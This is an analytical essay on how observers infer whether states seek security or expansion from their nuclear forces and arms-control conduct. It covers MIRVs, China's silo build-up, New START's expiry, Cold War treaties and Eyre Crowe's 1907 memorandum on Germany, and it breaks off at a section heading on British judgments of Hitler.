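Jervis thought most periods of history came closest to the world in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons look alike. Observers then have to judge a state's aims by how many weapons it has, as the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain did in January 1939. When Mussolini told him that Hitler was arming for defence, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. The number of nuclear weapons a state needs for defence depends on how many its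 rival could destroy in a first strike.

### Forces for retaliation and forces for a first strike

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of attack and defence. No country can reliably protect its cities from a large nuclear attack, so its safety depends on being able to retaliate. Missiles that can survive an attack and then destroy the attacker's cities are defensive, since firing them first would only bring retaliation. *Counterforce* weapons, which can destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before it launches them, are offensive. Defences that protect a state's own cities are also offensive, because a state with both might hope to attack without suffering much in return.

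A government that builds only retaliatory forces gives up the chance to disarm its rival, which suggests that it mainly wants safety. First-strike forces are harder to interpret. A government may build them to coerce others, but also because it fears that war is coming and wants to limit the damage, or because it has promised to protect allies. Jervis pointed out that an American ability to answer a Soviet attack on Western Europe with nuclear weapons also threatened the Soviet Union.

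Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of greedy powers and 40% of security-seeking powers would build first-strike forces. An observer who initially sees a 40% chance that the rival is greedy should raise that estimate to about 54% after finding such forces, or lower it to 25% after finding only retaliatory forces.

The two kinds of force have become harder to tell apart since 1978. Jervis classed submarine missiles as retaliatory partly because he thought they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, but American submarine missiles can now destroy missile silos.

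### How multiple warheads make both sides less safe

A missile with *multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles* (MIRVs) carries several warheads that can each strike a different target. Two states that want only safety can both become less safe by building such missiles.

Suppose two rival states each have 100 missiles in silos, and a warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it targets. If every missile carries one warhead, a state that fires all of them will destroy about 80 of its rival's missiles. The attacker will then have none left, and its rival will have about 20.

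If every missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at each silo using only 67 missiles. A silo has a 4% chance of surviving both, so the rival keeps about 4 missiles with 12 warheads. The attacker still has 33 missiles with 99 warheads.

Let *m* be the number of warheads on a missile and *k* the chance that each warhead destroys its target. A missile that aims each warhead at a different silo destroys *mk* missiles on average. With one warhead, *mk* cannot exceed 1, so the attacker uses up at least as many missiles as it destroys. With ten warheads and a *k* of 0.8, one missile destroys eight.

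Each state may have added warheads only because it feared the other's missile defences. If few of its missiles would survive an attack, it would want each remaining one to have a better chance of getting through those defences. But the same warheads could destroy the rival's silos, and the rival has to plan for that. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) warn that leaders in a crisis may feel pressure to fire before they lose their missiles.

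The Cold War partly followed this pattern. The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970, partly to get past Soviet missile defences and partly to strike more Soviet military targets. It kept them after a 1972 treaty limited those defences. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union's 308 largest missiles could carry about 3,000 warheads, or about three for each of the 1,000 American Minuteman silos. Many Americans took this as a sign that Moscow wanted to be able to win a nuclear war.

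An observer can sometimes tell whether a state wants MIRVs, which let one missile strike several separate targets, to get past defences or to attack its rival's weapons. A state that only needs to get past defences can use decoys, or a cluster of warheads that all fall around one target, like those on some American submarine missiles in the 1960s. Neither lets one missile destroy several silos. If a state chooses MIRVs when these simpler measures would be enough, it probably wants to be able to attack its rival's weapons, though it may want this out of fear.

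### China's build-up

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it now has about 620. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) put the total in the "low 600s" through 2024 and projected more than 1,000 by 2030.

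The two counts agree partly because they are not fully independent. Working from the forces they could observe, Kristensen and colleagues could reproduce the Pentagon's figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new silos. Their estimate therefore includes many warheads for missiles that China is still deploying.

American projections of China's arsenal have often been too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's 2020 estimate was in the low 200s. The Pentagon has also stopped repeating its 2022 projection of about 1,500 by 2035. Even that number would be less than half of the current American stockpile of roughly 3,700.

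China could reach the 1,000 warheads projected for 2030, but only if it speeds up production. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it added about 20 warheads in 2025. To reach 1,000 by January 2030, it would have to add about 95 a year.

China's new silos are easier to count than its warheads. Since 2020 China has built about 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles in three northern desert fields, and it is adding 30 for an older liquid-fuel type. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 of the desert silos contain missiles. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, could not confirm this from satellite images but notes that the Pentagon may have other intelligence.

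The design of the desert fields fits a search for safety fairly well. They lie deep inland, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, and the silos are about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would need at least one warhead for each. Kristensen and Korda do not think the missiles there carry MIRVs, although China has had the technology since the early 1980s and has put multiple warheads on some other missiles since 2014. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that aimed two at each silo would use 640 warheads to destroy at most 320.

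China is also far from being able to disarm the United States. Aiming two warheads at each of the 400 American silo-based missiles would take 800, more than China's whole stockpile, and American submarines could still retaliate.

### No first use and launch on warning

China has pledged since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". The United States has never made such a pledge. China's promise alone is weak evidence of its intentions, because nobody could enforce it during a war. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have privately reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably also consider first use if defeat in Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule.

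China makes its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first more believable by storing most of its warheads away from its missiles. This makes a surprise attack slower to prepare and easier to detect. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had at most about 34 warheads deployed with its forces in January 2026. If China starts keeping warheads on its silo missiles, observers will have less reason to believe the pledge, even if the wording stays the same.

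Silo missiles are also well suited to *launch on warning*, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. According to the Department of Defense, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of its launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Ground radars could then confirm the warning. In December 2024 China practised launching several long-range missiles in quick succession.

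Kristensen and colleagues think these preparations do not necessarily mean China has adopted a more aggressive posture. It may only want to be able to disperse its forces and launch them quickly in a crisis. The United States and Russia have similar systems and insist they are stabilising.

Launch on warning is weak evidence of greed, since a state that planned to strike first would not need to wait for a warning. A state planning a conventional attack might still want this posture to deter its rival from striking its missiles. Its main danger is that a false alarm could start a war neither side wanted.

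### Secure retaliation or cover for coercion

Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, argues that China's nuclear forces have always followed its leaders' view of the main enemy. In the 1980s the leaders judged the force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and stopped building weapons and producing fissile material. That force could hardly retaliate against the United States, which Beijing came to see as its main adversary after 2011. In Zhang's account, China decided the scale of its new force during the military reforms of 2015–16, mainly because it feared that American counterforce weapons and missile defences would leave it unable to strike back.

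The halt in the 1980s is good evidence for this reading, because a government that wanted as many warheads as possible would have kept building them. But China was much poorer then and wanted to spend its money on economic growth, so the halt may not show how it would behave today.

Even a state that wants only to retaliate may need a large force. Suppose China wants 20 warheads to reach American cities, and expects 10% of its force to survive a first strike and half of the survivors to get past missile defences. It would need 400 warheads, or 800 if it expected only 5% to survive. Observers can estimate how many warheads China has but cannot see what survival rate its planners assume.

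Many American officials see a more threatening purpose. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that Xi's order to be ready to seize Taiwan by 2027 was driving the build-up (EurAsian Times, 2026). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs (Year in Review)* includes the nuclear expansion among Beijing's preparations for a possible conflict. The Pentagon thinks China probably wants its nuclear weapons to discourage outsiders from joining a conventional war. If China could retaliate after any American first strike, an American threat to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan would be harder to believe, and China might feel freer to attack.

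Defences have helped an aggressor in this way before. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France could not enter German territory and would change their foreign policies. A secure retaliatory force could likewise protect a frightened China, shield a China that planned to use force over Taiwan, or do both if China had both motives.

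The timing of the build-up counts slightly against Cotton's explanation. If Zhang is right that China decided the size of the force in 2015–16, it did so before announcing its 2027 military goal in 2020. But Taiwan may have influenced the earlier decision too.

China's regional missiles are probably better evidence of its intentions toward Taiwan than its desert silos are. The DF-26 can reach Guam with either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Since 2018, China has increased its launchers for this missile from 18 to about 300. Kristensen and colleagues think that about 100 nuclear warheads are for these missiles. The Pentagon believes that China is probably also seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. China could threaten to use such weapons against American bases if it were losing a war. It might also want them to answer a limited American strike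 without destroying cities, and the United States already has a low-yield warhead on some submarines.

| What to watch | Would favour secure retaliation | Would favour cover for coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead numbers | Growth slows when American missile defences stop growing | Growth continues even if American forces and defences stay the same |
| Desert silos | One warhead per missile, with some silos empty to waste an attacker's warheads | Several accurate warheads per missile |
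| Regional missiles | Few nuclear warheads, stored separately | Many low-yield warheads, with exercises that combine nuclear threats and an invasion or blockade |
| Conduct in a Taiwan crisis | China repeats its no-first-use pledge and keeps its forces at normal alert | Leaders hint at exceptions for Taiwan, or raise nuclear alert levels to keep the United States out |

So far, the single warheads in the silos and the slower growth of the stockpile suggest that China wants secure retaliation. The regional missiles point somewhat towards coercion. China probably built the silos mainly because it feared an American first strike, but we can infer little from this about what it would do once it felt safe from one. Kristensen and colleagues also list national prestige, a greedy motive, among China's probable reasons for building the silos.

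### American forces as seen from Beijing

A Chinese analyst applying the same tests would find much more first-strike capability on the American side. The United States has about six times as many warheads as China, and its war plans have typically focused on an adversary's nuclear forces and other military targets. In 2025 it completed the first B61-13, a bomb designed partly for "harder" military targets. It is also replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers.

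American missile defence can look threatening to Chinese leaders even though it could not stop a full Chinese attack. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage only 11. But if an American first strike had left China with ten single-warhead missiles, the same interceptors might stop most of them.

Kristensen and colleagues note that the United States does not intend its existing missile defense system to stop Chinese missiles. This has been harder for Chinese planners to believe since January 2025, when President Trump ordered a much larger shield that would also protect against attacks by major powers.

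The United States could want all of these forces to protect itself and its allies. It has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and its NATO partners, and it began aiming at enemy nuclear forces during the Cold War, long before it considered China its main rival. North Korean missiles also give it a reason to want a missile shield. American officials may overlook how threatening a shield looks to Beijing, as Richard Perle overlooked how an arms buildup would look to Moscow.

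A greedy United States would want the same forces so that it could coerce China. If it could destroy most of China's missiles and intercept the rest, it could threaten war to separate Taiwan from China permanently or to force political change in Beijing.

To distinguish these possibilities, Beijing could watch how many interceptors the United States builds. A number that matched North Korea's arsenal would suggest that Washington wants security, while one large enough to stop Chinese retaliation would be more worrying. Beijing could also watch for efforts to track its missile submarines. Jervis suggested that a state could show restraint by giving up anti-submarine research, but he admitted that it might need the research to learn whether its own submarines were safe. The US Navy also needs anti-submarine forces to protect its ships from submarines that carry no nuclear weapons.

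The number of warheads on American land-based missiles is another clue. By 2014 the United States had reduced all its Minuteman missiles to a single warhead each, which made them much less useful for a first strike. This was only modestly reassuring because the United States kept spare warheads in storage. Since New START expired in February 2026, no treaty has prevented it from putting them back.

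If the United States reloaded its missiles with additional warheads, that would be weaker evidence of greed now than before China built its silos. Aiming two warheads at each of 350 new silos takes 700, so even a United States that wanted only to limit the damage from a Chinese attack would have reason to deploy more. China would still have to plan for what those warheads could do. Zhang expects the size of China's build-up to depend heavily on American counterforce weapons and missile defences, so China would probably respond by adding more warheads of its own.

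## Reading arms control talks and other agreements

If the United States and China agreed to limit their warheads and missile defences, neither would need to keep adding weapons in response to the other. Signing might also be evidence that a state wants only security, since it would give up weapons it could have built. But states preparing for war have signed arms agreements too, and some signatories have cheated for years.

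### Four questions about an agreement

To judge how much an agreement reveals about a state's motives, an observer can ask:

1. What did the state give up that it wanted? A limit on ships it could not have built anyway costs it nothing.
2. Would the other side see cheating?
3. Did the state keep complying once compliance hurt?
4. What else could explain the signature? The state may be saving money, freezing a lead, or buying time until it is stronger.

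The chance of detection affects whether a state will cheat. Let *d* be the chance that the other side notices a violation, *G* what the state gains if nobody notices, and *L* what it loses if somebody does. The state gains on average from cheating when (1 − *d*)*G* is larger than *dL*. To remove that average gain, *L* has to be at least as large as *G* if *d* is 50%, and at least 19 times as large if *d* is 5%.

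The chance of detection also determines how much an observer can learn from a clean record. Suppose 70% of greedy states would cheat on a treaty, and 10% of security-seeking states would too, perhaps because they fear that the other side is cheating. An observer initially thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival is greedy, then sees no violations. If inspectors would catch 90% of cheats, the observer should lower that estimate to about 21%. If they would catch only 5%, the estimate should stay above 39%.

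### The naval agreement of 1935

In June 1935 Germany promised Britain that it would keep its fleet to 35% of the tonnage of the British Empire's fleets. Hitler gave up very little, because the Treaty of Versailles had left Germany with a small navy and its shipyards would need years to reach the new limit. The German fleet was still well below 35% when Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, so the limit had never forced Germany to hold back.

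Germany gained a good deal from signing. Britain accepted naval rearmament that Versailles prohibited, and angered France by doing so without French consent. Germany also cheated on a related 1937 agreement that capped battleships at 35,000 tons. It declared that the *Bismarck* would meet this limit, but the finished ship displaced more than 41,000 tons.

A British official could have noticed in 1935 that the Anglo-German Naval Agreement's limit on the German fleet would not affect German shipbuilding for years, and that Germany's signature was therefore almost no evidence of peaceful aims. Britain still had reasons to sign, since it also had to worry about the Japanese navy and a German renunciation would at least serve as a warning. But Germany renounced the agreement six weeks after its troops had occupied Prague, too late for the warning to be of much use to Britain.

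### Missile defences and the Krasnoyarsk radar

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each could defend two small areas, reduced to one in 1974, with at most 100 interceptors in each. Nationwide defences can support a first strike, so a greedy state would have given up something valuable by signing if such defences would have worked.

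Missile defences did not work well, and an attacker could overwhelm them by adding warheads. The US Senate had saved the American programme by a single vote in 1969, and the United States shut down its only site in 1976, within months of completing it. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow but had reason to fear a race against American technology. Both governments therefore had good reasons to sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, whatever their motives.

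Cheating was fairly easy to see because large radars take years to build and satellites can photograph them. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward, which made them less useful for guiding interceptors to defend the interior. In 1983 American satellites found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. Moscow insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government, which had already accepted intrusive inspections under the INF Treaty, admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

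Some American officials had taken the radar as a sign that Moscow was preparing a nationwide defence. A less alarming explanation is that the Soviet Union needed to close a gap in its warning of missiles launched from submarines in the Pacific, and built inland because that was cheaper than building on remote Arctic permafrost. If so, Soviet leaders broke the treaty to save money, then lied about it. That was a good reason to insist on verification in future treaties, but weak evidence that they wanted to attack anyone.

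The United States also strained the treaty. In 1985 the Reagan administration reinterpreted it to allow more testing of space-based defences, and Moscow complained that new American radars in Greenland and Britain violated it. In 2002 the United States withdrew, as the treaty allowed, and then built the interceptors in Alaska and California that now worry Chinese planners.

### A ban without inspections

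The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments began to understand the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989.

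A government that took comfort in the lack of proven Soviet violations during the 1970s made the mistake described in the one-in-twenty example above. But even the discovery of cheating did not show why the Soviets had cheated. Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the United States was secretly keeping its own biological weapons, and American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false information about American research. The Soviet Union could therefore have built its weapons out of fear.

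The United States gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, because President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. Renouncing them without waiting for the Soviet Union was better evidence of restraint than signing, but still only modest evidence, because a country with thousands of nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones.

### Preventing accidents without trust

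In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their manoeuvres, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other. Their officers met regularly, mostly out of public view, to go over incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

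Both navies kept planning to sink each other's ships, but they could cooperate because neither gained from a collision and the crew of an endangered ship would see a violation at once. A greedy state also wants to avoid an accidental war, so it was about as likely to sign as a state seeking security. The agreement was valuable because it made an unwanted war less likely, whatever either side's aims.

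The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement could not settle disputes about where ships were entitled to go. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea.

The United States and China have similar disputes around Taiwan and in the South China Sea. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The summit also produced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but adds that analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

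By mid-November the memorandum was making slow progress. Tserkovny (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, relays a *South China Morning Post* report that disagreements inside the American administration were the cause. If that is accurate, the delay is weak evidence about Chinese intentions.

China's past use of such channels is more informative. The two militaries have held regular talks on maritime safety since 1998 and agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and agreed to restore them only when Xi and Biden met in November 2023. Chinese officials have long worried that safety rules would make it easier for American forces to operate near China's coast. American ships patrol there far more often than Chinese ships patrol near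 California, so the fear of an accident may help China keep them away. China could reason this way whether it wanted only security or hoped to control those waters. Observers will learn more about the memorandum's value from whether both sides answer the telephone in the next crisis than from the signing.

### Xi's statements of 2015

An observer cannot judge compliance without knowing exactly what a state promised. On 25 September 2015, beside President Barack Obama at the White House, Xi made two statements that many Americans consider broken promises.

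In an agreement on hacking, the American and Chinese governments said they would not conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. This left them free to spy for military and political purposes. Chinese hackers who stole a jet engine design for the air force would not be breaking the pledge, but they would be if they stole it to help a Chinese airliner manufacturer. Because the same stolen file could serve both purposes, an American investigator might trace the theft to Beijing and still be unable to prove a violation.

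The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by the China-based groups it followed had fallen sharply, starting in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking that May, and China was also reorganising its armed forces, so it is hard to say how much the pledge contributed. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the pledge, which China denied. The United States had given up little, since it said it already did not steal secrets to help its companies. But leaked documents had shown that it spied on foreign firms, including the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, and a Chinese analyst would also find it hard to prove what that spying was for.

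Xi also said that China did "not intend to pursue militarization" in the Spratly Islands, where it had built artificial islands on reefs that several countries claim. China later installed anti-aircraft guns on the islands, and American officials said in 2018 that it had added anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles. Chinese officials replied that putting defensive equipment on their own territory was not militarisation, and that American patrols were militarising the sea. An American destroyer had sailed close to one of the artificial islands a month after Xi spoke.

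The Chinese defence is unconvincing on the missiles, because few people would call an island with missile batteries unmilitarised. But Xi had described an intention, which can change, and he did not say what would count as militarisation. The episode is a good reason to discount vague Chinese assurances, though it is weaker evidence about whether China would keep a treaty banning specific weapons from the islands.

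### New START after the inspections stopped

Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Satellite images can show silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so inspections were important for checking the warhead limit. Before the pandemic, the two sides conducted 18 inspections a year, according to CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* (2026). They stopped during the pandemic and never resumed.

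In 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* describes this as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine, and adds that Russia continued to honour the treaty's limits. The US State Department, however, said that without inspections it could not confirm that Russia complied with the warhead limit throughout 2024.

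Even if Russia kept to the limits, it was still fighting a war to take territory from Ukraine. A state can be greedy towards a neighbour and still prefer to avoid a nuclear arms race with the United States, especially when a war is using up its money. Compliance with a treaty is therefore mainly evidence of what a state wants on the issues that treaty covers.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had proposed that both sides observe its main limits for another year (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Trump first called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

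Russia would have given something up under its offer, because it has more warheads in reserve than the United States. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told the Senate that Russia could move ahead quickly if both sides began adding warheads to their missiles. But the offer would not have limited Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover. Thomas DiNanno, an American official, called that gap an "intolerable disadvantage". The offer also did not restore inspections, so it would have been hard to tell whether Russia was keeping its word.

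The American refusal is just as hard to read, because either fear or greed might lead the United States to want more warheads. It now has to deter two large nuclear powers, and *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that arms control was impossible without China because of its "vast and rapidly growing stockpile". But DiNanno also pointed out that the United States had undeployed warheads it could use. CFR cites estimates that it could deploy about 1,900 more within a decade, and reports that Congress has provided $62 million to reopen missile tubes on submarines. Russia's envoy in Geneva told Sputnik, in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), that Washington had let the treaty lapse because it was ready to use this capacity.

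The end of inspections makes these suspicions harder to test. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START negotiations, told CFR that intelligence estimates would become less precise and that cautious commanders would "probably ask for more stuff".

### The three governments on new talks

By late 2026 all three governments said they favoured nuclear restraint, but on terms that suited them.

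| Government | Position on new talks | Why a security-seeking state might hold it | Why a greedy state might hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Wants a new agreement that covers China and all Russian nuclear weapons | It faces two nuclear rivals, and a treaty with one would not limit the other | It can expand its arsenal while blaming the others for refusing |
| Russia | Wants talks with the United States on replacing New START | It fears American warheads and missile defences, and a race would be expensive | It can keep its lead in short-range weapons and threaten its neighbours with them |
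| China | Has long said that the largest arsenals must shrink first | Its arsenal is much smaller, and limits might leave it unable to retaliate | It gains time to build forces that could shield an attack on Taiwan |

The Russian government complained in September that talks with Washington should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. In October China's disarmament ambassador told a UN committee that the country with the largest arsenal should make "drastic and substantive reductions", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). In February China had urged Washington to accept the Russian freeze, which would have limited the two larger arsenals but not China's.

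Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first meeting of its kind. In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), they declared that their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The declaration contains no limits, so no country gave anything up and there is nothing to cheat on. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the three countries, together with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

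The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement before the meeting left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Xi may have softened the policy or may only have been polite to two guests. Trump said that morning that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will cut 2,000 American weapons. If Trump's account is right, Beijing has not dropped the demand. A cut of that size would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, still almost three times as many as China has.

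Agreeing to talk is also weak evidence of restraint. Feng (2026) argues in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands* that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat to end it, to win concessions from Washington. A state that can win concessions this way has reason to attend talks even if it would never accept limits on its weapons.

### What refusing talks shows

A state that refuses talks may be planning to build forces for an attack, but a weaker state can have good defensive reasons to refuse, because inspections would show an enemy where to aim. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's territory. Soviet leaders rejected the proposal as a plan for spying. They had far fewer long-range bombers than many Americans feared, and secrecy helped hide the shortfall.

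China's desert silos present the same problem. Suppose only 100 of the 320 contain missiles. An attacker would need 640 warheads to aim two at every silo, but only 200 if it had recently learned from inspectors which silos were full and China had not yet moved the missiles. A treaty could limit this danger by letting inspectors check only a few silos at a time, but China would still give up more protection than the United States, which has many more warheads on submarines.

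Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of greedy states and 75% of security-seeking states would refuse inspections if they were much weaker than their rival. A refusal should then raise a 40% estimate of greed only to about 44%. If the two sides had equally secure forces, perhaps only 30% of security-seeking states would refuse, and a refusal should raise the estimate to 67%. China's refusals will therefore be more worrying if its arsenal keeps growing and it still rejects limits once its forces could clearly survive a first strike.

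Secrecy is a poorer excuse for refusing steps that reveal little about a state's forces, such as giving notice of missile tests or discussing how to handle a false alarm. American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, even though further talks would not have exposed its silos. Beijing was using the talks to put pressure on Washington over Taiwan, much as Moscow had used New START to put pressure on it over Ukraine.

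The United States has also refused steps that would reveal little about its forces. China has proposed that the nuclear powers pledge not to use nuclear weapons first against one another, which would not require anyone to open silos to inspectors. Washington has declined, mainly because it has promised to defend allies and wants the option of using nuclear weapons first if a conventional war goes badly. A Chinese official who already suspects the United States of wanting to coerce China will find that explanation hard to accept, as will an American who thinks China wants Taiwan when hearing Beijing's reason for ending the 2023 talks.

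## How governments have judged rivals, and where they erred

Officials seldom quantify their judgments of a rival's motives, but some have explained their reasoning in enough detail for historians to check it against the rival's own records. Governments have trusted leaders who were planning a war, and have spent years watching for attacks that nobody was planning.

### Crowe and Sanderson on Germany

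In his *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907), Eyre Crowe reviewed twenty years of British quarrels with Germany to work out what Germany wanted. Crowe was a senior clerk at the British Foreign Office, born in Leipzig to a German mother. He wrote that in disputes over Africa, Samoa and China, Germany had made demands, Britain had given way, and Germany had then made new demands. He compared Germany to "a professional blackmailer". In 1905 Germany had threatened France over Morocco, hoping to break up the new understanding between France and Britain, but the threat drove the two closer together.

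Crowe thought two explanations fitted Germany's conduct. Germany might be aiming to dominate Europe and the seas, or it might have no clear plan and be pushing for trade and influence wherever it saw an opening. He noticed that a Germany plotting to overthrow Britain should have kept Britain friendly until its navy was ready, but it kept picking fights. He also wrote that, in either case, Germany would be wise to build as powerful a navy as it could afford, so the fleet that alarmed the British public could not show which explanation was right.

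Eyre Crowe concluded that Britain did not have to decide whether Germany was planning to dominate Europe or merely drifting. A drifting Germany might adopt such a plan at any time, and a Germany that came to dominate Europe without planning to would be just as dangerous. He recommended letting Germany expand its trade peacefully, building two warships for every German one, and refusing further one-sided concessions. He pointed out that France had become easier to deal with after Britain stood firm against it at Fashoda, on the Upper Nile, in 1898.

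Whether a government can ignore motive in this way depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *g* be the chance that Germany has a plan to dominate, *h* the harm to Britain from conciliating a Germany that has one, and *c* the harm from being firm with a Germany that doesn't. Firmness is the better policy if *g* is above *c*/(*c* + *h*). If *h* is nine times *c*, firmness is better whenever the chance of a plan is above 10%. Crowe in effect assumed that *c* was close to zero, because he expected firmness to win the respect of any German government. If firmness would instead frighten Germany into arming faster, *c* could be large, and Britain would need to know whether Germany had such a plan.

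Thomas Sanderson, who had been the Foreign Office's top official until 1906, wrote a long reply from retirement. His successor, Charles Hardinge, was surprised and complained that Sanderson was "taking up the cudgels for Germany", according to The Spectator's *The Entente and the War* (1928). Sanderson thought Germany was touchy and overeager because it had been united for only 35 years and felt insecure between France and Russia. He also applied Crowe's test to Britain. If taking territory was a sin, he wrote, Germany's sins since 1871 were "light in comparison to ours". He added that to foreigners who read the British press, the empire must look like a giant sprawled across the globe that screamed whenever anyone came near its fingers or toes.

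Crowe wrote objections in the margins of Sanderson's reply, but beside most of its closing paragraph he noted that he agreed and had said practically the same. Both men opposed making concessions to Germany without getting anything in return, and both wanted to let it expand where British interests allowed. That supports Crowe's claim that people who disagree about motive can agree on policy. They still differed over how to deal with Germany day to day, since Sanderson wanted to consult it early to avoid offending it.

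The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, called Crowe's memorandum "most valuable" and sent it to the prime minister. A colleague thought Crowe had paid too little attention to the German emperor, who was like "a cat in a cupboard" and might jump out anywhere.

German records partly support both the view that Germany was following a plan and the view that its policy was drifting. In June 1897 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz named England as Germany's most dangerous naval enemy and designed the fleet to fight it. But German diplomacy often looked more like drift. The emperor, for example, had been reluctant to make the visit to Tangier that set off the Moroccan crisis, and went because his officials pressed him.

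According to Classics of Strategy, some scholars regard Crowe as a prophet whose government acted too late, while others think he helped create the hostility he predicted. It is hard to decide between these views because Germany's later conduct was partly a response to Britain drawing closer to France and Russia in these years. Henry Kissinger ended *On China* (2011) with Crowe's memorandum, worried that Americans and Chinese might each come to treat the other's strength as a threat, whatever the intentions behind it.

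### What leaders and intelligence services look at

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence governments actually use. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), she read more than 30,000 documents on Britain's view of Nazi Germany and on how the Carter administration and the second Reagan administration saw the Soviet Union. She tested three theories:

- **Capabilities.** Observers infer a rival's intentions from changes in its military forces.
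- **Behaviour.** Observers rely on costly acts other than arming, such as invading a weaker country, withdrawing from one, or signing a binding treaty.
- **Selective attention.** Leaders rely on evidence that is vivid or fits what they already believe, while intelligence services rely on what they are best at measuring, which is usually weapons. This is Yarhi-Milo's own theory.

For each case, she checked whether judgments changed when a theory predicted they would, and whether officials gave the reasons it predicted. She did not ask whether the judgments were correct, because that would require knowing what the rival's leaders intended.

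### British judgments of Hitler

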